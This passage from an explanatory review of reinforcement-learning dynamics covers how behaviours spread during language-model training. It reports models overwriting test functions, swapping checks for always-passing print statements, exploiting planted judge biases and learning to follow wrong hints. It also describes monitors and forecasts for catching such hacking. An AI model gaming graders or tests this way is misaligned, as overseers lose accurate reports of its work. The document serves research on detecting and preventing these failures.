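Here v_i is the gradient of response i's log probability with respect to the model's output scores, and it takes much less space to store than U_i. For G responses, the index is about 1 if their gradients are unrelated and G if they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the average for models before reinforcement learning. With 16 responses and gradients of equal length, an average cosine similarity of 0.0009 between pairs is enough to reach it.

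In the researchers' example GRPO run, the index passed the threshold early in training, well before accuracy collapsed. But on a set of multiple-choice science questions, concentration could occur without a collapse in accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the small number of possible answers. The index also doesn't identify which strategy is taking over, and it would probably rise when a model converged on a better format, as models did in many of Zhao and colleagues' runs.

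*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports direct counts that support the claim that reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions. After training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model produced fewer distinct kinds of solution in 14 of 15 comparisons. In Python, the number of problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

That doesn't show that narrowing causes the collapse in accuracy. The best evidence for a causal link comes from Huang and colleagues' attempt to prevent narrowing. They prompted the model with four different methods for each problem and added a penalty when some gained probability faster than others. On one set of competition problems, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best ordinary training method. The prompts alone didn't improve results on those problems.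 Keeping the strategies in balance therefore seems to matter, although the penalty could also have stabilized training in some other way.

### Separating changes in the model from changes in the prompts

When developers measure shares on training rollouts, the prompts can change as well as the model. The overall share of a strategy is

share = Σ_g q_g · s_g

where q_g is the fraction of prompts of type g and s_g is the strategy's share on those prompts. The change between two checkpoints splits into two parts:

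change in share = Σ_g q̄_g · Δs_g + Σ_g s̄_g · Δq_g

A bar means the average of the two checkpoints, and Δ means the change between them. The first sum is the part due to the model, and the second is the part due to the prompts.

Suppose a model can alter the tests in 10% of its tasks and does so in 20% of those, so it tampers in 2% of all tasks. Later, it can alter the tests in 40% of its tasks and does so in 25% of those, so it tampers in 10% of all tasks. Its tampering rate on tasks that allow it rose by 5 points, and such tasks made up 25% of the total on average across the two periods. The change in the model's behavior therefore accounts for 0.25 × 0.05, or 1.25 points, of the 8-point rise. The other 6.75 points come from the change in tasks.

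The mix of prompts can change unintentionally during training. DAPO, one of the training methods that Huang and colleagues tested, trains the model only on questions with both correct and incorrect rollouts. As the model improves, easy questions drop out and harder ones make up more of the data. If the model uses different strategies on hard questions, the share of each strategy in that data will change even if the model's behavior on each question stays the same.

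Using the same diagnostic prompts at every checkpoint removes this effect, but the overall share still depends on which prompts the developer chose. With equal numbers of evaluation and inversion problems, the share of forward reasoning would stay at 50% even as the model learned which problems to use it on. Developers therefore need to estimate the share separately for each type of prompt. That was easy for Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who had designed both types. With ordinary training data, developers may not know which differences between prompts matter. For instance, grouping coding tasks by programming language would miss a model that tampers only when it can edit the tests.

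Frequent measurements matter too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, so only one fell during the 40-step shift. Training rollouts, which are available at every step, could fill the gaps between checkpoints if the developer records the type of each prompt.

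## What makes a strategy's share grow during training?

When developers use the same prompts at every checkpoint, any change in a strategy's share comes from the model, apart from sampling noise. Each training update makes some responses more likely and others less likely, so a strategy's share grows when the responses that show it become more likely overall. George Price published an equation in 1970 that describes the same process in natural selection, and Soubki and colleagues applied it to the reinforcement learning of language models.

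### The Price equation

A trait is any measurable property of a response, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. Each response y to a prompt x has a trait score s(x, y), and the trait level T is the average score over the model's responses. If the score is 1 for responses that a labeler flags and 0 for the rest, the trait level is the behavior share.

The effect of an update on a response is the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

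ω(x, y) = p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)

A response with ω = 1.2 has become 20% more likely. Averaged over the old model's responses, ω is exactly 1, because the probabilities sum to one both before and after the update. Weighting the old model's responses by ω also turns any average over them into an average over the new model's responses. With E for an average over the old model's responses, the change in the trait level is therefore

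ΔT = E[ω · s_new] − E[s_old]

= ( E[ω · s_old] − E[s_old] ) + E[ω · (s_new − s_old)]

= Cov(ω, s_old) + E[ω · Δs]

The last line is the Price equation. The covariance term, which biologists call selection, is positive when responses with high trait scores gain more probability than average. The second term, transmission, measures changes in the score of the same response. It is zero if the developer keeps the same labeler throughout, because a response labeled sycophantic at one checkpoint is also labeled sycophantic at the next. If the developer switches to a stricter labeler halfway through, the share can jump even if the model hasn't changed, and the transmission term includes that jump.

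For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance simplifies to

ΔT = T(1 − T) · (ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ is the average ratio for responses with the trait and ω₀ the average for the others. Suppose a model tampers with tests in 10% of its responses, and an update makes the tampered responses 1.18 times as likely and the others 0.98 times as likely. The share rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.20, or 1.8 percentage points, to 11.8%.

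The equation follows from the definitions and requires almost no assumptions about how training works, only that the old model could already have given every response the new one can. Experiments therefore can't refute it and can only show how well a developer can estimate its terms from a limited number of responses.

The covariance is still useful in practice because estimating it can be less noisy than measuring the change directly. For a direct measurement, the developer samples responses from both checkpoints and subtracts one share from the other, so the result includes noise from both samples. With 1,000 responses from each checkpoint and a share near 5%, the standard error of the difference is about 1 percentage point. To estimate the covariance, the developer samples only from the earlier checkpoint and computes the probability of the same responses under the later one. If ω, the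 ratio of the later probability to the earlier one, typically differs from 1 by 0.1, the standard error is about 0.07 points. The advantage shrinks for long responses, whose probabilities can change a lot in one update because each is a product of hundreds of token probabilities.

Soubki and colleagues first tried the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait's correlation with quality varied between simulations. GRPO made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, even though the rewards were identical in every simulation. With at least 64 sampled responses per update, the estimated trait level ended within about half a percentage point of the true one.

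### Learning to follow wrong hints

Soubki and colleagues call this effect trait hitchhiking. They looked for it by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, on their hinted arithmetic questions, which have four options each. In five conditions, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a sixth condition had no hints. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They trained three models in each condition for 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

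The sycophancy measure compares a model's answers to the same questions under two different wrong hints. It is 0 if the hint makes no difference and 1 if the model always copies it. The hints used different wording from training, so a model couldn't score highly just by reacting to a familiar phrase.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other three conditions, the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. Adding up the covariances from all 100 updates gave an estimate of the total change in sycophancy. Averaged over the three models in each condition, this estimate was always within 0.033 of the directly measured change.

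This is good evidence that the estimates work for short responses. The models could write at most 16 tokens, and the researchers saved a checkpoint after every update. With long responses or widely spaced checkpoints, a few responses with very large values of ω could dominate the estimate.

### By-product or useful shortcut?

Soubki and colleagues describe sycophancy here as a trait that the reward didn't explicitly target. That is true, but it doesn't mean that sycophancy had no effect on the reward. A model that can't do the arithmetic and guesses will be right 25% of the time. It can do better by using the hint:

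| Hints that are right | Reward for always copying the hint | Reward for guessing among the other three options | Effect of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | Almost none |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | Almost none |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | Model follows nearly all |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | Model follows nearly all |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | Model follows nearly all |

When hints are right 25% of the time, copying them is no better than guessing, but when they are right more often, copying earns more reward than guessing. For a small model that has to answer (36 + 22) × 6 with almost no room for intermediate steps, a hint that is right half the time may well be more reliable than its own arithmetic. The results fit this explanation, so sycophancy seems better described as a shortcut to the reward than as an accidental by-product.

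When hints were right only 10% of the time, avoiding the suggested option would have beaten guessing by only 5 percentage points. If the models had learned to avoid it consistently, their sycophancy scores would have fallen to about −0.33, but they stayed near zero.

Animal breeding gives a clearer example of a by-product. Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails, which nobody thinks made them tamer. To tell a by-product from a shortcut in a language model, a developer could change only the trait in a set of responses and score them again. In this experiment, replacing a wrong answer with the hinted one often changes the reward, but adding a compliment to a math solution shouldn't change it if the grader checks only the final number.

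A shortcut stops increasing reward if the developer removes whatever makes it useful, in this case by making the hints no better than chance. A by-product, however, will keep spreading as long as it is correlated with high reward, so the developer has to break the correlation or penalize the trait. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the trait score from the reward, but they didn't test this.

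Their second experiment more closely resembles the fox example. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on grade-school math problems and tracked 15 internal features, patterns of activity that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, had learned to pick out. The reward depended only on the answer. At the start, five features correlated positively with correct answers, five correlated negatively, and five had almost no correlation. The researchers trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so the same response always had the same feature scores and the transmission term was zero.

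The positively correlated features generally became more active and the negatively correlated ones less active, while the rest stayed close to where they started. Estimated and measured changes for single updates had a correlation of 0.98. But the features stopped changing after about three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change well but not its extent.

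### From accounting to forecasting

Soubki and colleagues state that the Price equation accounts for changes without forecasting them. A developer can calculate ω only after the update, because the calculation needs the next checkpoint. A forecast needs an extra assumption that links ω to something the developer can measure before the update.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes an equation of this kind. Beam is a language model with 501 billion parameters from the AI company Reflection, which trained it by reinforcement learning on more than 100 million rollouts. If π is the share of rollouts that show a behavior and L = log[π/(1 − π)] is its log-odds, then

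dL/dt ≈ 2κηg · π(1 − π)

Here g is the behavior's reward advantage, the average reward of rollouts that show the behavior minus the average reward of those that don't, divided by the standard deviation of reward among rollouts for the same prompt. The behavior's share grows when g is positive and shrinks when g is negative. The product κη sets how strongly training moves the model.

A policy with only two possible responses shows where this form comes from. Suppose it chooses between tampering and solving the problem according to a score for each, and L is the difference between the scores. Under GRPO, the average update to the tampering score is proportional to gπ(1 − π), and the other score gets an equal and opposite update. L therefore changes twice as fast as either score, which gives the factor of 2.

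The factor π(1 − π) appears because GRPO compares the rollouts in a group with each other. If no rollout tampers, the update has no tampering to reinforce, and if all of them do, it has no other behavior to compare tampering with. Reflection's researchers relied on the same principle when they trained Beam to admit when it didn't know an answer. They chose questions that the model sometimes answered and sometimes declined to answer, because it learns nothing from a question when every response gets the same reward.

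Huang and colleagues derive a related rule that isn't limited to two responses. A response's probability changes in proportion to its current value times the sum of the pushes from all the sampled responses. Each push counts more if the model often samples the response it comes from, and if that response and the one being pushed tend to rise together. A rare strategy therefore grows slowly, both because each of its responses starts from a low probability and because few similar responses push it up.

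Reflection reports that measurements taken before reinforcement learning predicted whether misbehaviors would grow or shrink. Even predicting the direction would be useful, since a developer could fix the tasks that reward a misbehavior before weeks of training, though an early warning also depends on timing. The result is weaker support for the rest of the equation, because predicting the direction requires only the right sign for g, and any model in which better-rewarded behavior spreads would make the same prediction.

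### How much warning would there be?

If g stays constant, the equation gives the time a behavior takes to spread. Writing c for 2κηg, the share grows at the rate

dπ/dt = c · π²(1 − π)²

and the time it takes to go from a share of π₀ to one half is

t = (1/c) · [ 1/π₀ − 1/(1 − π₀) + 2 · log((1 − π₀)/π₀) ]

A behavior that starts at a 1% share takes about 108/c to reach half of all rollouts, and its share is below 10% for about 95/c of that time. If c is 0.1 per training step, it reaches half after 1,082 steps and is below 10% for the first 949.

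A common alternative is to assume that the log-odds rise at a constant rate, so that the odds grow by the same percentage at every step. The two assumptions divide the time very differently:

| Rise in share | Time under the Beam equation | Fraction of the total | Fraction of the total if log-odds rise at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 51/c | 48% | 15% |
| 2% to 10% | 44/c | 40% | 37% |
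| 10% to 50% | 13/c | 12% | 48% |

Under the Beam equation, detecting the behavior at 2% of rollouts leaves a time of 57/c before it reaches half of them, more than four times the 13/c left by detecting it at 10%. Detection at 2% requires about five times as many responses if the labels are free of error, and up to about 25 times as many if the labeler sometimes flags clean responses. A developer who waits until the behavior is common enough to notice in a small sample may have very little time left.

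Extrapolating from the early trend can greatly overestimate how long a strategy will take to spread. Suppose a developer sees tampering rise from 1% to 2% over 500 steps. If the log-odds rise at a constant rate, tampering will take another 2,770 steps to reach 50%. Under the Beam equation, it will take only about 550. The developer can't determine from two points which forecast is right, so the cautious choice is to plan for the shorter one.

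The starting share matters even more. A strategy that starts at 0.1% takes about 1,013/c steps to reach one half, over nine times as long as one that starts at 1%. At c = 0.1, that is more than 10,000 steps. A strategy this rare might never become common in a run of ordinary length, even though the reward favors it throughout. If the developer doubles the run's length or raises the learning rate, the strategy could take over without any change in the tasks.

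Shares this small are hard to measure. If the true share is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 rollouts contains one example on average, and none 37% of the time. Estimating the share with a relative standard error of 25% takes about 16,000 rollouts, and the forecast time is about as uncertain as the estimated share. Deng and colleagues, who also model hacking in log-odds, substitute a small positive share when they see no hacking in the starting model. Under the Beam equation, changing that substitute from 0.1% to 0.01% would make the forecast time almost ten times as long.

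At very low shares, chance also affects the training run. With a share of 0.1% and eight rollouts per group, only about one group in 125 contains a rollout that uses the strategy. The equation describes the average update, but a few lucky early samples can give a rare strategy a much faster start.

The reward advantage may also change. Suppose tampering always passes the tests and honest attempts pass 40% of the time. While tampering is rare, the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.49, so g is 0.60/0.49, or 1.2. On harder tasks, where honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, g is 4.4, so tampering would spread more than three times as fast from the same starting share. If the model learns to solve 90% of the tasks honestly, g falls to 0.33. A developer therefore needs to remeasure g as the model improves, separately for easy and hard tasks.

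Before tampering appears often enough to compare rewards, the developer could instruct a copy of the model to tamper and score the results. The candidate strategies built for a mixture fit could be scored too, provided they tamper the way the model itself would.

### When strategies earn the same reward

A strategy's share can also grow when it earns no more reward than its main rival. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the AI safety group Geodesic, examines a policy with three possible responses, two that earn the same reward and one that earns less. Whichever of the two better responses starts out more likely pulls further ahead, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often. Barzdukas and colleagues had already proved that under continuous training the ratio of its probability to the other's always increases.

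The effect can be very large. In a hypothetical case, two good responses earn the same reward and start with shares of 2% and 1%, while the other 97% of responses fail and earn nothing. By the time only 1% of responses fail, the first good response has a share of 97% and the second has 1.9%.

When the two good responses start out equal, chance determines which one wins. The Geodesic researchers simulated training with a limited number of samples per update and found that runs from the same starting point ended very differently. Smaller groups and higher learning rates made the outcomes vary more. So a developer who sees a harmless strategy win in one run can't assume it will win in the next.

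The researchers then gave the two responses different rewards. Solving a task properly earned 0.8 on average, because the model could solve only 80% of the tasks, and hacking earned 1 because it always worked. If the two started out equally likely, the policy learned to hack. If hacking started out rare, the policy first learned to solve the tasks properly, then switched to hacking after enough further training.

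The growth equation can be used to estimate how long that delay could be. Suppose that proper solutions start at 10%, with the rest failing, and that hacking is rare enough to ignore. For solving against failing, c is 1.6, and proper solutions take about 76 of the equation's time units to reach 99%. Hacking's advantage over solving is only 0.2, so c is 0.4, and if hacking has a share of 0.1% at that point, it needs about 2,500 more units to reach one half. A developer would see the model learn the task and then behave well for more than 30 times as long as the learning took, and could easily mistake this for evidence that the training was safe.

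In a final version of the model, two motives produce the same behavior on the training tasks but different behavior on others. Since the reward depends only on behavior, the more common motive gains share, just as the more common response did. Training behavior is the same whichever motive comes to dominate, so tracking the shares of actions on the training tasks wouldn't reveal which one did.

These models leave out the penalty that some developers use to keep the policy close to its starting point. With that penalty, the best possible policy is

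π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting policy, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Two responses to the same prompt with the same reward get the same multiplier, so the ratio between them stays as it was. In the example with shares of 2% and 1%, the good responses would end up with about 66% and 33% instead of 97% and 1.9%.

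*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that the overall share of passes that are hacks can still be misleading. Suppose a model passes an easy task 80% of the time, and 5% of those passes are hacks. It passes a hard task only 5% of the time, and 60% of those passes are hacks. If both tasks are equally common, hacks make up 8% of all passes. With a very weak penalty, the best policy passes both tasks nearly every time. Hacks still make up 5% of passes on the easy task and 60% on the hard one, but they now make up 33% of all passes.

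In this example, the model hacks more because it fails less, and most of its passing responses on the hard task were hacks from the start. It hasn't come to prefer hacking over solving on either task. The overall fraction of hacks rises whenever hacks are more common among passes on tasks the model usually fails than among passes on tasks it usually solves or hacks successfully. So a developer can learn something about the risk before training by checking how many of the model's few successes on hard tasks are hacks.

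Real training can fall between these extremes because it may stop long before it reaches the best policy. Zhao and colleagues' models usually converged on one solution format despite such a penalty. This looks more like the Geodesic model than a fixed ratio, although the formats in those runs also differed in accuracy.

### Would more varied training favor reward-seeking?

The Price equation gives a single total for each update, but a developer who wants to stop an unwanted trait also needs to know which part of the training is producing it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in terms of quantities developers can measure. The researchers checked it against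 several reinforcement learning setups.

Under this framework, training on more varied tasks with the same amount of computation should favor strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Developers often add new environments to make a model more capable, and few would expect the variety itself to change the model's motives.

*Physics of RL*, a post that presents a simple mathematical model of reward-seeking, helps explain why the prediction could hold. The model sorts every rollout into one of two groups, according to whether the policy reasoned about how to get reward. The expected reward in environment i is

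R_i = p_i · a_i + (1 − p_i) · b_i

where p_i is the share of reward-seeking rollouts, a_i is their average reward and b_i is the average reward of the others. The second group relies on what the post calls local skill, meaning habits that work in one environment and may be useless elsewhere.

If a_i is higher than b_i, training increases p_i. But training also improves both kinds of skill, and each improves faster the more the policy uses it. When reward-seeking is rare, nearly all the practice goes to local skill. Local skill can then catch up before reward-seeking spreads, in which case reward-seeking stays rare. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with an advantage and local skill improves slowly enough. It can also win from an equal start if its own skill improves very quickly.

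Adding environments can favor strategies that apply to many of them. A policy that learns to think about the grader in one environment may do so more often in others, so every environment gives that strategy more practice, while a trick for one puzzle gets practice only from that puzzle. Redwood Research makes the same argument informally in *Fitness-Seekers*, which gives as one reason to expect such motives that training reinforces widely applicable patterns in more situations.

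The growth equation can show the effect with a fixed amount of training. Suppose that a local trick starts with a share of 1% in its own environment and has c = 0.5 per update, so it needs 216 updates there to reach one half. Reward-seeking has a smaller advantage, with c = 0.1, but carries over completely between environments, so every update counts. If training divides its updates equally between the environments, the number of environments above which reward-seeking gets to one half first depends on its starting share:

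| Starting share of reward-seeking | Updates to reach one half | Environments needed for reward-seeking to win |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,082 | More than 5 |
| 0.1% | 10,128 | More than 46 |
| 0.01% | 100,174 | More than 462 |

This is a simplification because it treats the two strategies as spreading independently, but it has the same pattern as the results in *Physics of RL*, where reward-seeking needed more environments to win when its starting share was lower. That relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot, and it stayed that way in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting conditions and in how similar they were to each other.

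If the pattern holds for language models, a very low starting share of reward-seeking offers only limited protection. Making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start would delay it until training used roughly ten times as many environments.

The prediction depends on the post's assumptions that reward-seeking carries over between environments at least as well as local skill does, and that it gives the policy an advantage on average. Readers of the post questioned both. One pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking, so varied training might favor general problem-solving just as much. Another suggested that reward-seeking may depend on local skill, since knowing what a grader wants is of little use to a model that can't do the task. In that case, the extra reasoning could be a disadvantage with no benefit. A third thought that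 context-specific motives might lead a model to effective strategies faster than thinking about reward would.

During Beam's training, a habit carried over from one environment to another. Reflection trained the model on tasks that sometimes required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the researchers then noticed it asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. They reduced the problem by adding one penalty for unnecessary content, including such questions, and another for withholding content, for example by asking for clarification instead of answering. This supports the idea that habits transfer between environments, but asking questions is a much simpler habit than reasoning about a grader, so it doesn't show that reward-seeking transfers well.

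Direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it increased during the training of an OpenAI model, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such increase in OLMo 3. Neither result tests the prediction about variety, because that would require comparing runs that differ only in the number of environments.

*Physics of RL* describes existing training runs as too complicated to test the model on. It instead proposes fine-tuning language models so that reward-seeking starts out fairly common and helps in some environments, then training them on single environments and on larger sets. Researchers could then measure how much each skill carries over and check whether reward-seeking can win from a lower starting share when there are more environments.

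## Can the start of reward hacking be detected or forecast from behavior?

The Beam equation uses one starting share and one reward advantage to forecast how a behavior will spread. But a coding model may hack often on some problems and never on others, and what it learns on one problem can carry over to the rest. Deng and colleagues therefore built SimHack, a simulator that tracks each training problem separately. Before a training run begins, SimHack predicts when hacking will become the majority behavior.

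Their main environment closely matches one from *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*. The model gets a LeetCode programming problem and is told that a function called run_tests(), which the prompt doesn't show, will evaluate its solution. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the grader runs that too, and gives full reward if the solution passes either the real tests or the model's own.

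Models rarely try to overwrite the tests at first. In an earlier experiment with this loophole, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, did so in 0.09% of its responses before training. It learned to exploit the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it hacked in about 79% of its responses to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also wrote its own test function.

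### Simulating each problem

For each problem, SimHack tracks the shares of rollouts that are correct, hacking or neither. It starts from shares measured before reinforcement learning. For each batch, it samples rollouts for the batch's problems from their current shares, then updates the shares for every problem in the training set, including those outside the batch.

Each update changes a number Δ_k, which is how far training has moved the log-odds of behavior k relative to "other" responses. If s_k is the starting share of behavior k, its current share is

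share_k = s_k · e^(Δ_k) / Σ_j s_j · e^(Δ_j)

where Δ is zero for other responses. Suppose the responses to one problem start at 10% correct, 1% hacking and 89% other. If training raises Δ to 0.5 for correct responses and 2 for hacking, the shares become about 14.6%, 6.5% and 78.8%.

Leaving out a term that smooths changes over recent steps, the update is

Δ(t+1) = Δ(t) + ρ · [ A · Δ(t) + b ]

The step size ρ follows the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the changes that training has already made, and b adds new ones. SimHack calculates A and b from the batch, weighting each correct or hacking rollout in proportion to its effect on the GRPO update.

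A hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on all the others. With 992 problems and two behaviors, nearly 4 million such effects are possible, far too many to estimate separately from a few training runs. SimHack instead gives each behavior on each problem two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects others and one for how others affect it. Combining the lists gives the size of every effect. The researchers chose the numbers under which the shares recorded in a set of reference runs were most probable.

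### How accurate were the forecasts?

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, with more than 19.3 million rollouts. The runs used 33 recipes, which differed in starting model, problem order, number of rollouts per problem, learning rate and similar settings.

The main accuracy figures come from a smaller set of runs. The researchers fitted SimHack to 10 runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, all with the same recipe. They then simulated training Qwen3-4B with eight recipes, 100 times each, and had also trained the model 10 times with each recipe. For each recipe, they repeatedly split the 10 real runs in half, using five to test the forecasts and the other five for a competing estimate of the onset, the step at which half of the rollouts are hacking.

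| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between estimated and actual onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onsets (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

A simulator fitted to a smaller model can beat real runs of the target model because onsets vary so much between runs of the same recipe that five runs give a noisy estimate. The five runs used for testing are just as noisy. If the test used averages instead of medians, a forecast that exactly matched the average of all 10 runs would have half the error of the five-run estimate, or about 11.8%. SimHack's forecasts are therefore about as accurate as this test could show.

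One recipe, with a lower learning rate, had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts. When that happens, the researchers record the last step of training as the onset. Without that recipe, the errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

The last row of the table covers runs in which hacking takes over early, so it may matter most to a developer who wants to stop a run in time. SimHack had almost no advantage there, and it did worse than five real runs for three of the eight recipes.

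Simulation also takes less compute than training. The 10 small reference runs took about 133 GPU hours in total, while a single run of Qwen3-4B took about 49. Each extra simulation takes almost no compute. But the researchers measured the starting shares with 1,024 responses to each problem, about a million in total. That is about 17 times as many as in an average training run in their dataset, and a developer would have to repeat the measurements for every starting model.

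### Why the starting rate isn't enough

Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. This is consistent with the Beam equation, because a higher starting share brings an earlier takeover only if everything else stays the same. Even with the same starting model, changing the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the problems could shift the onset substantially. More rollouts per problem could make onset earlier, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack that training can then reinforce.

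Wu and Tang (2026) show in *From Rebound to Remedy* that the early rate of hacking can be misleading. They trained two small language models that had permission to rewrite the test function. From the first step, the models tried this in many rollouts, but most attempts failed because the models wrote tests that their own code couldn't pass. From about step 10, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always pass, and successful hacking became the dominant behavior. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

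Attempts at hacking became rarer over the first 25 steps, so a developer who watched only those steps might have thought that the problem was going away. Whether and when hacking returned depended on how much reward the models could earn honestly. On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them and never returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner.

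Competition from honest solutions may also explain why, in SimHack, reward hacking began earlier when easy problems came first than it did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

The researchers then used the simulator to choose four promising orders from a set they had designed by hand, and tested them in real training. On average, hacking took 96.6% longer to reach half of the rollouts than it did with four standard orders. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before that point, a relative gain of 4.7%. The delay is useful, but up to half of the rollouts could still be hacks before that point.

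These forecasts apply only to hacks that a detector already recognizes. If the labeler misses a hack that fails the real tests, the rollout goes into the "other" category, which SimHack treats as having no influence on later behavior. But in real training, a missed hack that earns reward will spread like any other. The reference runs must also come from the same environment and pool of problems, so a developer must already have seen smaller models learn the hack.

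### Planting a known bias in the grader

Coding hacks are fairly easy to confirm because developers can run a complete set of hidden tests. When the grader is a language model that judges medical advice or writing, there is no equivalent. This is why Wang and colleagues planted known biases in their judge. In their environment, called CHERRL, the reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the response and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers record both parts, so they can see how much of the reward comes from the bias.

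Dividing the average bonus by 0.5 gives the share of all responses with the feature, so the thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 that Wang and colleagues set for the average bonus correspond to shares of 16% to 24%. They use the most common date from their 12 pairs of thresholds as the onset. CHERRL therefore dates the onset much earlier in the takeover than SimHack does.

Because the date depends on the thresholds, Wang and colleagues call it an operational reference, not ground truth. To check that people could see the features too, five of the researchers separately rated the feature as absent, weak or dominant in 120 responses, without knowing when in training each response came from. All five agreed on 85 of them.

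The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks with four biases, one bias per run. Hacking emerged in six of the eight runs:

| Planted preference | Task | Onset (step) | Early odds ratio | Onset estimated from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closings | Health questions | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| Certain closing phrases | Health questions | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| Certain words, such as "empower" | Following instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
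| A three-part format | Following instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the feature appearing in good responses with its odds in the rest during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses. Features with higher ratios generally took over sooner. This looks like trait hitchhiking, in which the feature spreads along with good responses, so the planted bonus applies to more examples.

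The odds ratio could forecast the onset of reward hacking because it uses only early rollouts. But six runs are too few to establish how reliable it is, and in one of them the onset came just eight steps after the measurement ended. Calculating the ratio also requires the clean score, which a developer wouldn't have in ordinary training.

Once a model had found a bias, it seemed to exploit it more slowly if the feature was harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of them but only 66% of the time for the three-part format. Use of that format also grew unusually slowly, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

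The last column of the table gives estimates of when hacking began from a language-model agent that searched the training logs for signs of it. Wang and colleagues gave the agent the rollouts and their total scores, but not the clean scores or any hint about the planted bias. The agent could read responses from any step, count features and run its own analyses. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the three-part format, whose onset is also the most sensitive to the choice of thresholds. A simpler monitor that judged a few responses at each of 16 fixed steps, without comparing responses across steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

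However, the agent had the logs of the whole run, so it could notice that late responses were full of the word "empower" and then look for when that began. A live monitor at step 116 couldn't do this. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an agent can work out afterward when hacking began than that it can detect hacking early.

### Estimating the rate of hacks too rare to observe

If a model hacks once in 50,000 responses, a developer who samples a few thousand will probably see no hacks. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, which involves steering the model toward the rare behavior, then correcting for how unlikely its responses would have been without steering.

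To find natural ways to steer the model, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of it on coding exploits that had no reasoning attached. When they let this copy reason before answering, it often still produced an exploit and usually explained its plan. They took the first few words of that reasoning, had the original model continue from there, and checked whether it produced an exploit. The estimated rate is

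rate ≈ average of [ E · p(opening) / q(opening) ]

E is 1 if the response is a successful exploit and 0 otherwise. The opening has probability p under the model being studied and q under the fine-tuned copy. If every opening is 10,000 times less likely under the model being studied than under the copy, and 20% of the openings lead to an exploit, the estimated rate is 0.2 × 0.0001, or one in 50,000.

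The researchers tested this on GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, as it learned to exploit flawed graders. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning because it let them run more experiments and made the learning curve more predictable. They checked the estimates against exploit rates measured by sampling the model directly.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Directly measured rate |
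|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low. Later estimates were too high, and some were above 1, which is impossible for a probability. This can happen when a few openings with very large p/q dominate the average.

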